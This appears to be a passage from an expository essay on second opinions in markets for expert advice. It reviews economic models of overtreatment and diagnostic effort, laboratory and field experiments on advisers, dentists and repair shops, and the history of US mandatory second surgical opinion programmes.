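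If the tests cost €10, as in the first example, even a market this bad is impossible. Technicians would do no tests for less than €20, and customers would pay at most €13 for that level of effort. An earlier version of the paper, *Second Opinions and Price Competition Inefficiency in the Market for Expert Advice* (1998), likewise found that under some kinds of contract nobody gains from the market.

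Pesendorfer and Wolinsky therefore concluded that price control can raise welfare. Such control makes the careful market possible but cannot guarantee it, because customers who expect no technician to do the tests will stay away at any price. Their bleak prediction for free prices also depends on a delicate balance. If technicians in the low-effort market became slightly more careful, more customers would find checking worthwhile, which would give technicians reason to become more careful still. That would start the undercutting again, so it is hard to say where the market would end up.

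Their advice conflicts with the models of lying, in which letting mechanics set their own prices helped because an honest mechanic could prove his honesty by charging unusual prices. Fixed medical fees may therefore protect patients from careless doctors but expose them to dishonest ones. A regulator would have to know which problem is more common, and couldn't learn that from patients' complaints.

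### What a match proves

Customers in this model can rely on matching diagnoses only because the model assumes that wrong guesses never coincide. That assumption is reasonable for a laptop with hundreds of possible faults but poor for the sciatica patient, whose surgeon says either "operate" or "wait". Two surgeons who each tossed a coin would agree half the time. Lazy experts also don't guess at random. A technician who wants to avoid contradiction will name the most common fault, and so will the next one. The more often wrong answers coincide, the weaker the evidence from a match.

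The second opinion must also be blind. If the owner mentions what the first technician said, the second can repeat it without opening the laptop. The two diagnoses then match, and he has the same 50% chance of a sale as if he had done the tests, but saves €10. Ordinary medical second opinions have this weakness because the second doctor knows the first diagnosis.

### Taking the advice and buying elsewhere

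Customers can also cheat experts by accepting a careful diagnosis and then buying the treatment from a cheaper seller who offers no advice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2009), in *Experts vs. discounters*, showed how this can stop experts from diagnosing honestly, even when a customer can prove that the product failed her.

Suppose a customer needs either a basic computer or a powerful one and doesn't know which. Each is equally likely. The basic one costs a shop €400 and the powerful one €800. A specialist shop can find out what she needs by spending €30 worth of time on her. Discounters sell both models at cost and give no advice.

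Customers will believe the specialist only if he makes no profit on the powerful computer, because otherwise he would recommend it to everyone without asking questions. He therefore has to recover the cost of his advice from the basic model. Only half his customers buy it, so he must charge €60 above cost. That markup would tempt him to recommend the basic model to everyone, so he also needs to offer a warranty. If he pays €120 whenever the basic model proves too weak, recommending it without asking questions also earns him nothing on average.

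These prices make him honest, but they also tell the customer that he charges €60 too much for the computer he has just recommended. If going to a discounter costs her only €40 in time and embarrassment, she will go. The specialist is left with the buyers of powerful computers, on whom he earns nothing, and stops giving advice. In general, a specialist who always diagnoses honestly can survive only if

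s ≥ c/(1 − h)

where s is the cost of switching to a discounter, c the cost of the diagnosis and h the chance that the customer needs the expensive product. Selling the powerful computer at a loss would also solve the problem, but the customer couldn't rely on such an offer, since a shop that wants to avoid the loss can say the model is out of stock.

The specialist can also survive by making his advice less reliable. In this example, he properly diagnoses the needs of four customers in five and recommends the basic model to the fifth without checking. A customer who is told to buy the basic model then knows there is a one in six chance that it will be too weak. This makes the specialist's warranty worth €20 to her, which, together with the €40 cost of switching, is just enough to keep her. One customer in ten goes home with a computer that can't do the job. The specialist skips some diagnoses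 deliberately, because customers would have no reason to pay for the warranty if he always did them.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's remedy is a diagnosis fee that the shop waives if the customer buys there. In the example, a fee of €20 is enough because it removes the customer's gain from going to the discounter. A customer told to buy the powerful computer can leave without paying, so the shop gains nothing by recommending it falsely. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that car and computer repairers commonly charge such fees. They also considered letting a manufacturer control which shops sell its products, but found this would create other distortions, such as sending some customers to specialists they don't need.

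The same fee would do harm in the laptop market, where customers can't claim on a warranty and have to protect themselves by collecting opinions. A customer looking for a match pays the fee at every shop except the one where she buys, so the fee raises the cost of checking just as a more expensive visit would. A fee above about €7 would stop customers from checking, and technicians would then stop doing the tests. Whether a waived fee protects or undermines good diagnosis therefore depends on whether the customer can prove that a repair failed.

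### Paying for the result

Bester and Dahm looked for a way to reward careful diagnosis when only the client knows whether the treatment worked. Their solution makes payment depend on what she reports and sets the payments so that she has no reason to lie.

In the garage example, the minor repair costs the mechanic €100 and the major one €700, and one car in five has a major fault. The mechanic could charge €700 for the major repair and €240 for the minor one, and agree to do the major repair for free if the minor one fails. The customer pays €240 whether or not the minor repair works, so she gains nothing by misreporting the result. A mechanic who gives everyone the minor repair without looking breaks even on average, because a fifth of his customers come back for the €700 job. He also breaks even if he gives everyone the major repair. But if he finds the fault first, he makes €140 on every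 minor repair and never has to do a second repair. He then earns an average of €112 a car before the cost of diagnosis, so he will diagnose if it costs him less than that. A fixed discount could return some of this profit to the customer without changing his incentives.

Bester and Dahm compare such contracts to a proposal to pay American hospitals a single price for a bypass operation and all related care in the next 90 days, including any readmission. A hospital paid this way bears the cost of its own mistakes.

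The scheme works perfectly if the client loses only money when the first treatment fails. It can fall short when delay also harms her, as when a patient spends months on exercises but needed an operation. Her doctor should then lose more after a failure, to reflect that harm. But if she pays less when she reports a failure, she has a reason to report one falsely. Bester and Dahm found that no contract with a single expert can fully solve this problem when diagnosis is moderately expensive and it is quite unclear beforehand which treatment the client needs.

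Two experts can solve this problem if one only advises and the other only treats. Suppose a working car is worth €1,000 to its owner, and everything is worth a tenth less if it comes one period later. Under one set of payments that satisfies Bester and Dahm's formulas, the owner pays €830 whatever happens, divided as follows.

| What happens | Adviser receives | Repairer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser prescribes the minor repair and it works | €730 | €100 |
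| Adviser prescribes the major repair | €130 | €700 |
| Adviser prescribes the minor repair and it fails | €0 | €830 |

The adviser earns €584 on average if he always prescribes the minor repair without diagnosing the fault, €130 if he always prescribes the major one, and €610 if he diagnoses the fault first. He will therefore diagnose if doing so costs him less than €26, the difference between €610 and €584, which is exactly what the diagnosis is worth to all parties combined. His pay under this scheme is far too generous, but he could pay a fixed sum for the job. The owner pays the same in every case, so she has no reason to lie about whether the repair worked.

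An independent adviser can therefore be careful as well as honest, but only if his pay depends on how the patient does, so a flat fee per consultation would not work. The repairer also has an incentive to do the minor repair badly, because he makes a €100 profit if it fails and no profit if it works. Bester and Dahm assume that he carries out the prescribed treatment properly and that the two experts don't make secret deals. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky also considered separating diagnosis from treatment and found that the market remained inefficient, but their clients could not tie payment to results.

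Dividing the work between experts can create new problems. *Information acquisition, referral, and organization* (Grassi and Ma, 2016) models two experts who can each treat a client or refer her to the other for a fee. Only one of them makes the effort to find out who suits her better, and some clients end up with the wrong expert. If the two form an organisation in which the one who refers must bear the other's costs, referrals become efficient. But the expert who receives the client then no longer bears his own costs, and he neglects the treatment.

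### When some experts are better than others

So far we have assumed that any expert who tries gets the diagnosis right. Real experts differ in ability, and a gifted one may have less reason to make an effort. Suppose one laptop technician can guess the fault correctly half the time without doing the tests. He loses fewer sales by skipping them than a less able technician would, and at a price of €40 he would do them only if all his customers were checking.

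*The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) studies a market where some experts always diagnose correctly, others are often wrong, and customers can't tell them apart. Each customer visits one expert and accepts his recommendation. If a minor treatment fails, she can't get a second treatment.

A poor diagnosis can be worse than none. In the garage example, a working car is worth €1,000 and one car in five has a major fault. If a mechanic's diagnosis is right 70 percent of the time, then out of every 100 cars he correctly finds a major fault in 14 and wrongly finds one in 24. When he thinks a car needs the major repair, it probably doesn't, so he does best to ignore his diagnosis and give every car the minor repair. His diagnosis is worth following only if it is right more than 86 percent of the time, so training that improves him from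 70 to 80 percent has no benefit.

More surprisingly, the able mechanics may give every car the minor repair too. If customers knew that a mechanic was able, he could earn €780 a car by giving each the repair it needs. But if he posts the prices for doing this, customers may suspect that he is one of the less able mechanics, who can post the same prices, and refuse to pay. Every mechanic then offers everyone the minor repair and earns €700 a car, and the able mechanics don't use their skill. Baumann and Rasch showed that extra lying can cancel out the benefit of better diagnosis, but here better diagnosis can be useless even though nobody lies.

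Liu and colleagues found that an efficient market is also always possible, provided that experts who earn the same from both treatments choose the one that is better for the customer. Competition between experts makes treatment cheaper but does not rule out the bad outcomes.

When Liu and colleagues let experts improve their accuracy through effort that customers cannot see, the experts make no such effort. The researchers note that this could change if experts cared enough about their customers, or if another expert checked the diagnosis. They also recommend making ability visible, for example through certification. Certification should help customers find a well-trained surgeon, but it doesn't show how carefully the surgeon examined a particular patient's scan.

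Fines are another option where customers can prove that a treatment failed. In this model, even a small fine rules out markets in which every customer gets the same treatment, because an able expert can offer prices that reward him for getting each case right. A large fine can backfire, because a mechanic who doubts his own diagnosis can avoid it by giving every customer the major repair, which always works.

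## What happens in experiments when clients can get a second opinion?

The models of lying and laziness are hard to check in real markets, because a researcher usually can't judge an expert's advice any better than the client can. Experimenters avoid this by creating the problem themselves. When they break a computer, for example, they know what repair it needs and can count how often experts recommend something else.

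### Does the chance to leave reduce overtreatment?

*Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services* describes a laboratory market in which some participants played experts who both diagnosed clients and sold them treatment. These experts could profit by providing a more expensive treatment than the client needed. Overtreatment fell significantly when clients could pay for a second opinion, as the models of lying predict. When second opinions were made cheaper, clients bought more of them, but overtreatment did not fall further.

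In the garage example, by contrast, cheaper visits made lying rarer, and customers then made fewer second visits. The laboratory clients seem to have reasoned differently. Schneider (2017) reports in *Determinants of Human Cooperation* that they sought second opinions less often than theory predicted, and the experimenters suspected that clients either disliked risk or believed most experts were honest. Experts may likewise have reacted to the mere possibility that a client would leave, without working out how likely that was. If so, cheaper search helps mainly by making each second visit less wasteful, which would explain why second opinions made this market more efficient only when they were cheap.

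Lower search costs look more beneficial in data from real garages. Rasch and Waibel found that corporate garages with more competitors nearby had less incentive to overcharge, which they attributed to customers being able to get a second opinion more easily. But places with many garages also differ in other ways from places with few, so these data can't isolate the effect of search costs as a laboratory experiment can.

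*Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) reports a field experiment that tested the threat of a second opinion more directly. A test patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 28 percent of them recommended some anyway. *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the experiment in which the patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website offering free advice and was waiting for a reply. Dentists then recommended unnecessary treatment slightly less often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The threat was weak, since the reply might never come and every dentist already knows that patients can see a colleague.

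Gottschalk and colleagues found that dentists who could offer an early appointment were clearly more likely to recommend unnecessary treatment than busier dentists. This gives some support to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's half-serious advice to choose an expert with a long queue.

### When a second opinion makes the first one worse

Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, found that an adviser can become less honest when he knows about a second adviser. They ran four online experiments with a picture of 900 dots, of which 301 were filled in. A client saw only nine of the dots and won a $5 voucher if she estimated the number of filled dots to within ten. In the first three experiments, her adviser knew the exact number but received $5 if her estimate was too high, and $10 if it was too high by at least 100. A second adviser earned $5 only if the client was accurate.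 In the first two experiments, he could study the whole picture for as long as he liked, but nobody told him the answer. Clients knew what each adviser stood to gain.

The first experiment had 146 first advisers. Of these, 48 worked alone, 51 were followed by a second adviser without knowing it, and 47 were followed by one and knew it. Those who knew overstated the number of dots by 173 on average, compared with 105 for the others. They also admitted more readily that they had tried to maximise their own payoff.

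The table gives the results of all four experiments, which had 146, 268, 215 and 632 first advisers.

| Experiment | Second opinion | First adviser's average overstatement | Clients within ten dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 120 | 29% |
| 1 | Yes, but first adviser unaware | 92 | 47% |
| 1 | Yes, and first adviser aware | 173 | 49% |
| 2 | None | 112 | 22% |
| 2 | Available for $2 | 173 | 40% |
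| 2 | Free and certain | 183 | 44% |
| 3 | Exact answer for $0.50 | 70 | 80% |
| 3 | Exact answer for $3 | 115 | 46% |
| 3 | Rough estimate for $0.50 | 142 | 16% |
| 3 | Rough estimate for $3 | 157 | 9% |
| 4, one round | None | 46 | 23% |
| 4, one round | Yes | 70 | 47% |
| 4, possibly more rounds | None | 37 | 21% |
| 4, possibly more rounds | Yes | 31 | 36% |

In the models of lying, a second opinion restrains the expert because he may lose a sale. The first two experiments left out that penalty by design. An adviser lost no business and faced no complaint when the client heard a better estimate, so the results show the effect of a second opinion when the first expert faces no penalty for being contradicted.

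Sah and Loewenstein think that a second opinion gives the adviser an excuse to put his own interests first, because the client seems not to trust him and somebody else will look after her. In the second experiment, advisers whose clients were certain to get a second opinion rated exaggeration as less unethical than advisers who worked alone did. Advisers whose clients merely had the option judged it as harshly as those who worked alone, but they exaggerated about as much as those whose clients were certain to get a second opinion. They may have used the excuse without admitting it, as Sah and Loewenstein suggest, or they may have had another motive.

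One possible explanation is that advisers exaggerate strategically to offset the second opinion. If a client averages two estimates, the first adviser has to overstate by 200 dots to move her estimate by 100. Sah and Loewenstein reject this explanation because first advisers in the third experiment exaggerated least when the second adviser knew the exact answer and cost only 50 cents, which is when they had the most to offset. But this result doesn't quite rule out strategy, because exaggeration is probably useless against a second adviser who knows the answer, so a strategic adviser might also stop exaggerating.

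The third experiment shows that quality and price matter, because advisers were more honest when the client could learn the truth at a low price than in the other three conditions. They may also have been more honest than they would have been with no second adviser, but this is less certain because the experiment had no such group. Advisers who worked alone in the earlier experiments overstated by 112 to 120 dots. If comparing them across experiments is valid, an expert second opinion at a low price improves the first opinion, and a poor one makes it worse.

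In the fourth experiment, neither adviser knew the exact number of dots, and the first could earn $5 if the client's estimate was accurate or $8 if it was at least 100 too high. The researchers told some advisers that there might be further rounds, in which the client could leave them. Among advisers with only one round, a second opinion raised the average overstatement from 46 dots to 70. Among those who might lose future business, it had no significant effect. The difference between the two groups is only marginally significant, but it is what the models of lying predict.

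Clients usually did better with two advisers, despite the extra exaggeration. In the first experiment, 48 percent of clients with two advisers were accurate, compared with 29 percent of those with one, and it made almost no difference whether the first adviser knew about the second. Clients with two advisers could have done better still by ignoring both. Each client saw nine dots, three of them filled in, so an estimate of 300, a third of 900, would have won the prize. But clients with two advisers raised their estimates by about 22 dots for every 100 that the biased adviser added.

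Second opinions did not always improve accuracy enough to justify their price. Each cost $2, so it had to raise a client's chance of winning the $5 prize by 40 percentage points to cover its price. In the second experiment, 48 percent of clients who bought one were accurate, compared with 20 percent of those who didn't, a difference of 28 points. Clients who could buy a second opinion took home $2.58 on average, including what remained of their initial $2, compared with $3.08 for clients who had no such option and kept the full $2.

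### Do experts work harder?

In all but the last of these experiments, the first adviser was given the answer. Real experts have to find it, and one way to measure their effort is to send them trained actors. Das, Holla and colleagues (2016), in *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery*, used this method in rural India, with local people posing as patients and describing symptoms of conditions such as asthma and unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain. Staff in public clinics spent about two and a half minutes on each visit and completed roughly a sixth of a checklist of essential questions and examinations. Private practitioners, most of whom had no medical qualification, spent about a minute and a half longer and completed more of the checklist.

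Some doctors worked in both kinds of clinic, and they did more for patients in their private practice. Their knowledge was the same in both places, so lack of skill can't explain the difference. They could evidently work harder when they had a reason to, and in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model, clients who compare diagnoses can give experts such a reason.

Schneider and Bizer (2017), in *Expert qualification in markets for expert services*, tested that model with 360 participants in Karlsruhe, who played 15 rounds in 45 markets of four clients and four experts. In every round, each client's problem was a number, such as 0.12, which an expert could learn by paying 1 unit for a proper diagnosis. Among experts who didn't pay, the less skilled were always wrong and the highly skilled were right half the time. Clients paid 2.2 units for each diagnosis and 5 for a repair, and the right repair was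 worth 13 to them. They could not see whether an expert had made the effort, but they could collect up to four diagnoses, and under the rules two matching diagnoses were always correct.

These are the results for markets with fixed prices and one highly skilled expert in four, as Schneider reports them.

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who bought after one diagnosis | 82% | 14% |
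| Clients who searched for a match | 18% | 68% |
| Experts visited per client | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Effort by less skilled experts | 69% | 74% |
| Effort by highly skilled experts | 0% | 45% |
| Chance that a diagnosis was right | 64% | 74% |
| Repairs that were wrong | 30% | 7% |

Clients checked diagnoses far more than was optimal in the model, but this cost them little. With diagnoses right 74 percent of the time, a client who bought at once could expect to gain about 2.4 units, while one who searched for matching diagnoses could expect about 2.0 and was almost certain to get the right repair. Staying out of the market was a costlier mistake, which clients made in 11 percent of cases even though either strategy would have been profitable.

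So many clients checked their diagnoses that experts would have earned more by making the effort every time. A less skilled expert gains from effort once 40 percent of his visitors are looking for a match. A highly skilled expert gains only once the share reaches 80 percent, because he is right half the time without effort, which helps explain why the better experts made less of it. Skill still helped overall. When three in four experts were highly skilled, 79 percent of diagnoses were right, and the share of problems solved rose from 76 to 87 percent.

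Schneider and Bizer also ran markets in which experts set their own prices. Clients bought a repair at least 90 percent of the time, although theory predicted that no expert would make an effort and every client would stay away. Experts did take somewhat less care. The chance of a correct diagnosis fell from 74 to 67 percent in markets with few highly skilled experts, and wrong repairs rose from 5 to 14 percent of the total in markets with many.

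The prices may be one reason. Experts charged nearly 3 units for a diagnosis instead of the fixed 2, and between 3.4 and 4 for a repair instead of 5. This shifted their income from repairs to diagnosis fees, which they received whether or not they were right, so they had less reason to be careful. Clients apparently did not draw this conclusion, since those who faced higher diagnosis fees tended to trust a single opinion more.

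All of these markets allowed clients to get several opinions, so they can't show how much effort experts would have made if clients could get only one. In theory they would have made none, but people in laboratories are often more conscientious than the theory predicts.

Prasad, Liu and Agarwal (2019), in *Personal research, second opinions, and the diagnostic effort of experts*, ran experiments with 244 participants in which the expert only diagnosed and somebody else provided the treatment. Some clients could do their own research before seeing the expert, some could get a second opinion afterwards, and some had no outside information. Experts made more effort for clients who could do research than for either of the other groups. The market was also more efficient with research, and clients preferred it.

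Timing may explain the result. A client who has done her research can judge a diagnosis as soon as she hears it, while one who could get a second opinion can use it to catch a careless expert only if she makes the effort to get it. Outside the laboratory, though, research can mislead clients. A patient who has read alarming things about slipped discs may push her surgeon towards the operation she expects.

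### What a shop learns when a customer mentions another opinion

Real experts can also draw conclusions from what a client tells them. Bindra and colleagues sent seven undercover customers to 103 computer repair shops in Berlin, Bonn, Cologne and Munich. Each customer brought a desktop computer worth about €750 that would not start because the researchers had destroyed both memory modules with a piezo-igniter, the device that makes the spark in many lighters. The computer was otherwise in perfect condition.

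At 33 shops, the customer said only that he had bought the computer used and that it didn't start. At 35 others, he added that he wanted a second opinion and that another shop had diagnosed a hardware problem, which was correct but vague. At the remaining 35, he said that the other shop had found a hardware problem and called it irreparable, which was wrong. Bindra and colleagues later dropped one shop from each of the second and third groups because those shops dealt only with software.

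Mentioning another opinion did not improve the repairs, but it did raise their price. Shops fixed the computer in 76 percent of cases when the customer said nothing, 68 percent when he mentioned a hardware problem and 79 percent when he said "irreparable", and these differences could easily be due to chance. Successful repairs cost an average of €189, €212 and €242 in the three groups. Customers in the two groups that mentioned another opinion paid about 20 percent more than those who said nothing, a statistically significant difference. The researchers had expected them to pay less.

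The finding about repairs is weaker than it looks, because the samples were small. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 16. If mentioning another opinion really raised the success rate from 76 to 90 percent, which would matter a good deal to customers, an experiment of this size would miss the improvement more than half the time. The evidence on prices is stronger, but an unexpected result from 75 repairs needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

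The models make the higher prices less puzzling. In the garage example, mechanics held back from lying only because they couldn't tell which customers were on a second visit and would accept anything. The undercover customers revealed that they were on a second visit. Bindra and colleagues suggest this explanation and another, that the customers sounded naive. Someone who repeats that a repairable computer is irreparable shows that they know little about computers, and prices were highest in that group.

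Shops that heard the wrong diagnosis, that the computer was irreparable, don't seem to have copied it, since 27 of 34 repaired the computer anyway. That is mildly reassuring about informed second opinions, but a shop that agreed would have lost the repair, so it had good reason to check for itself. A wrong diagnosis that called for an expensive repair would have been a harder test.

The experiment also doesn't show why a quarter of the shops failed. In similar studies with easier faults, at least 95 percent succeeded. Bindra and colleagues mainly blame a lack of skill, because almost anyone can open a computer repair shop in Germany and a competent technician should have found this fault in under ten minutes. If they are right, the threat of being contradicted would not have helped these shops find the fault, and their customers needed to go elsewhere.

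*Reveal it or conceal it* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, estimates from the results what each way of shopping would cost. A customer who visits one shop and follows its advice can expect to spend €277, allowing for the chance that he needlessly replaces the computer. If he mentions an earlier opinion, the expected cost is €347. If he visits two shops, tells neither about the other and accepts the cheaper offer, it is €223.

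Most of the saving from a private second opinion comes from avoiding a needless replacement. Choosing the lower of two repair quotes saves only about €27, less than the €38 fee for another diagnosis. These estimates ignore the customer's time. They also probably exaggerate the harm of telling a shop about another opinion, because the shops that were told recommended a new computer more often, and with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

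### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ partly because the experts faced different consequences if they were contradicted. In the laboratory markets, experts could lose a sale when a client went elsewhere, and overtreatment fell once clients could do so. In Sah and Loewenstein's first two experiments, advisers had nothing to lose, and they exaggerated more when a second opinion was available. When advisers might lose future clients, or when the client could cheaply learn the truth, the second opinion no longer had this effect or may even have made them more honest.

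The timing of the other opinion also matters. An expert who expects his client to see somebody else has a reason to be careful. If she has already seen somebody else, he may reasonably think that she is tired of looking and will accept what he says. The dentists heard about an opinion still to come and the computer shops about one already given, so the studies test different things, even though both found little improvement in the advice or repairs.

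In both field experiments, the dentists and technicians in the comparison groups also worked in towns where any client could go to a competitor, so they may already have been more careful. The experiments therefore measured the effect of mentioning a second opinion, which could be zero or harmful even if the possibility of getting one makes experts behave better. The laboratory study of overtreatment compared markets with and without that possibility and found the clearest benefit, but its market was simplified and its clients had little at stake.

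A better field test would change the rules for a whole population of clients, so that experts knew a colleague would review their advice, whoever the client was. Researchers can rarely arrange this, but health insurers came close when they required second opinions before surgery.

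## Did mandatory second surgical opinions reduce surgery?

The first American programme of second opinions before surgery started in New York in 1972. Researchers at Cornell ran it with a union benefit fund, and in 1974 their leader, Eugene McCarthy, reported that the second doctors had not endorsed 18.7 percent of the operations they reviewed. This result interested Congress, according to *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a report by the US health department's inspector general. In 1976 a House subcommittee estimated that American surgeons had performed 2.4 million unnecessary operations in 1974, which cost $4 billion and caused 11,900 deaths. The subcommittee wanted the government to require second opinions before non-emergency surgery under Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, and Medicaid, the state-run insurance for poor people.

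Some states required Medicaid patients to get second surgical opinions, and a growing number of employers required their staff to do so. Medicare never required them, but the federal government encouraged patients to get them.

### What the programmes required

Massachusetts had one of the earliest compulsory programmes. Around 1980, Medicaid there required patients to see a second doctor before it would pay for any of eight kinds of surgery, including disc operations like the sciatica patient's. If the second doctor advised against the operation, the patient had to see a third. If the third also advised against it, the patient could still have the operation and Medicaid would still pay. Officials explained these rules at a hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Aging, published as *Unnecessary Surgery* (1985).

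By 1990 fourteen states had compulsory Medicaid second-opinion programmes, and the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs* describes how their rules varied. Washington required second opinions for two operations, Colorado for 27, and Oregon for all elective surgery that involved a hospital stay. Nearly every state's list included hysterectomy and the removal of tonsils. Most states had chosen common and expensive operations, and few had updated their lists since.

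Seven states required the second doctor to come from an approved panel. Seven states barred the second doctor from performing the operation, six allowed it, and one had no policy. Eleven restricted the second doctor's business ties with the first surgeon. A witness at the Senate hearing who had collected six opinions on a heart bypass said that one came from a working partner of another of his doctors.

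In nine of the fourteen states, Medicaid paid for the operation even if the second doctor disagreed, while the other five required the second doctor's agreement. Ten of the fourteen paid nothing for an operation done without a second opinion.

The second opinions were informed rather than blind, and McCarthy told the senators that his programme often had to obtain test results from the first doctor.

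### Why voluntary programmes failed

In 1978 Medicare began trials in New York and Michigan that offered patients free second opinions. Only 1,763 patients in New York used the offer, while about 142,000 had surgery. In Michigan, 116 patients used it and about 44,000 had surgery. The government also set up a hotline and distributed more than nine million brochures, but the hotline received only about 1,000 calls a month nationwide.

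Some patients wanted second opinions but got them outside the trial. James Scott of the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which ran Medicare, testified that about 20 percent of the New York patients whose doctors recommended elective surgery were getting a second opinion on their own, compared with 2 percent through the trial. The trial mostly failed to attract people who were not already looking for one.

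Patients may also have worried about offending their doctors. McCarthy said that at least half of the patients in compulsory programmes asked the organisers not to tell their own doctor about the second opinion, although he knew of no case in which a doctor had retaliated. Witnesses from industry thought the main advantage of compulsion was that patients could blame the insurance company for the second opinion.

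Voluntary programmes also attract unusual patients. In one programme for Michigan car workers, only 1 to 3 percent of those eligible took part, and the second doctors did not endorse 30 percent of the operations, compared with 14 to 18 percent in McCarthy's compulsory programmes. Patients who volunteer probably already have doubts about the operation, sometimes with good reason.

### How much surgery fell in Massachusetts

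Researchers studied the Massachusetts programme more closely than any other. Among 2,501 referrals, the second doctors did not endorse 14.5 percent of the proposed operations. The rate ranged from 4 percent for gallbladder removal to 26 percent for disc surgery. The high rate for disc surgery is unsurprising because the criteria for it vary widely.

Surgery also became less common. A study published in January 1982 concluded that the programme had reduced the covered operations by 20 percent and saved Medicaid $3 to $4 for every dollar it cost. Later that year the research firm Abt Associates estimated a reduction of about 15 to 30 percent in five areas of the state, and a net saving of about $1 million a year. (The Inspector General's later history attributes the 20 percent figure to Abt.) Other states reported larger reductions, of about 35 percent in Michigan for the seven operations on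 its list and 33 percent in Wisconsin.

At the hearing, HCFA gave a figure of 23.8 percent for Massachusetts and divided it into two parts. About 3 percent of patients in the programme decided against surgery after a negative second opinion. But 1.3 percent decided to have surgery they would otherwise have declined, perhaps because a second doctor had reassured them. The net direct effect was therefore a reduction of 1.7 percent.

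If surgeons had performed 1,000 of these operations a year before the programme, they would have performed 762 a year during it. The second opinions themselves would account for only 17 of the 238 fewer operations. HCFA attributed the other 221 to the sentinel effect of the reviews on surgeons.

Abt estimated that the programme saved $4.33 for every dollar spent. If the avoided operations all cost about the same, the direct effect alone saved only about 30 or 40 cents per dollar, so the programme would have lost money without the sentinel effect.

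### Was it really a sentinel effect?

Nobody measured the sentinel effect directly. HCFA estimated it by subtracting the direct effect from the total fall in surgery, so the estimate includes anything else that reduced surgery in those years. Doctors may already have been operating less often for other reasons. Some patients may have given up on surgery to avoid another appointment, which would reduce surgery without changing what surgeons recommended. Surgeons could also have classified more operations as emergencies to avoid the review.

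McCarthy's figures suggest a very different division. He reported that surgical claims fell by 10 to 18 percent when companies and unions started compulsory programmes, and he called this the sentinel effect. But claims also fall when a patient cancels an operation after a negative opinion. In his data, second doctors did not endorse 14 to 18 percent of operations, and two-thirds to almost 80 percent of these patients never had the surgery. Multiplying these figures gives a direct effect of roughly 9 to 14 percent. If the claims covered the same operations, cancelled surgery could explain most of the fall, rather than the sentinel effect.

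Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted. McCarthy counted everybody who received a negative opinion and did not have the operation. Some of them would have backed out anyway, since patients often agree to elective surgery and then change their minds. Abt tried to estimate how many patients made a different decision because of the second opinion, which is the right question but harder to answer. The true effect of a typical programme may be somewhere between the two estimates.

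Saskatchewan's experience gives some independent support for the sentinel effect. McCarthy told the senators that the number of hysterectomies there fell by more than half after a medical committee started monitoring the reasons for them. The committee watched the surgeons, so the fall can't be explained by patients hearing a second opinion. But this too was a before-and-after comparison, and publicity about unnecessary hysterectomies could have influenced patients as well as surgeons.

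### The case against the early studies

HCFA took the Massachusetts results as a reason to oppose a compulsory programme for Medicare, arguing that any credible review would have the same sentinel effect. The government had just created peer review organisations, groups of doctors who checked hospital records and could deny payment, and Scott expected these to be enough. Richard Kusserow, the health department's Inspector General, disagreed, pointing out that these reviewers never examined the patient. He estimated that compulsory second opinions would save Medicare and Medicaid at least $150 million a year.

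Senator John Heinz, who chaired the hearing, asked whether HCFA had planned a controlled experiment to find out if second opinions would save anything beyond what peer review saved. Scott said it had not. Two years earlier, HCFA's research office had recommended a compulsory programme for Medicare with a three-year evaluation.

In 1986 HCFA proposed that state Medicaid programmes require second opinions for ten common operations, unless a state could show that its existing reviews worked as well. Congress would not allow a final rule until it received a report on the subject. As background for that report, Barton and Newhouse (1989) reviewed the evidence in *Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, also published in a journal as Lindsey and Newhouse (1990). They found that every study lacked something important, such as a proper control group, a full measure of costs and outcomes, or enough time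 and patients to show a change in the use of medical care. They concluded that the value of these programmes was still "an open question".

The missing control group matters most for the sentinel effect, which the studies inferred from changes over time. The cost measures can also overstate savings. If a patient avoids a disc operation but then has two years of physiotherapy, the saving is smaller than the price of the operation. McCarthy's estimate that one early programme gained $2.63 for every dollar spent included the value of work that patients didn't miss, which made up about a third of the gain and would not go to an insurer.

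Lindsey and Newhouse also considered mistakes by the doctors. Suppose that 90 of every 100 recommended operations are justified, and that the second doctor is wrong about one case in ten, whether or not the operation is justified. He will reject 9 of the 10 unjustified operations and 9 of the 90 justified ones. His nonconfirmation rate will be 18 percent, close to what McCarthy reported in 1974, but half of his rejections will be mistakes.

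If only 5 of the 100 operations are unjustified, the second doctor will still reject about 14, and two-thirds of those rejections will be mistakes. Because the nonconfirmation rate hardly changes when unnecessary surgery halves, it is a poor measure of unnecessary surgery. The Senate committee's staff nevertheless used figures from second-opinion programmes to suggest that 14 to 29 percent of prostate operations might be unnecessary, and projected Medicare savings of up to $1.2 billion a year. Norman Harberger, a chemical company executive who supported compulsory second opinions, warned the senators that a disagreement shows only that the doctors differ, and that it would be a mistake to assume the second one is right.

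A third opinion could catch many of these errors if the third doctor did not make the same ones. McCarthy's programmes offered one for free, but patients had used it fewer than 500 times in more than 128,000 cases. He took this as a sign that they were satisfied with two opinions. Many patients who heard conflicting advice therefore chose between the doctors on their own.

### Why the programmes declined

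Compulsory second opinions spread quickly in the early 1980s. Ten Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurance plans included them in 1982 and about 60 did by 1985, when McCarthy estimated that private programmes covered 15 to 20 million Americans. By 1990 the large insurers no longer actively marketed these programmes as a separate product. They told the Inspector General's office that the early savings were no longer possible because second doctors now usually agreed that the operation was needed.

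In the eight states with recent data in 1990, the share of second opinions that did not confirm the need for surgery averaged 4.9 percent. Michigan had the highest rate, at 10.6 percent, and closed its programme that year. About half of its patients who received a negative opinion had the operation anyway, and the state thought its ordinary hospital reviews could achieve the same result more cheaply. It also believed that doctors had become used to review and had changed how they practised.

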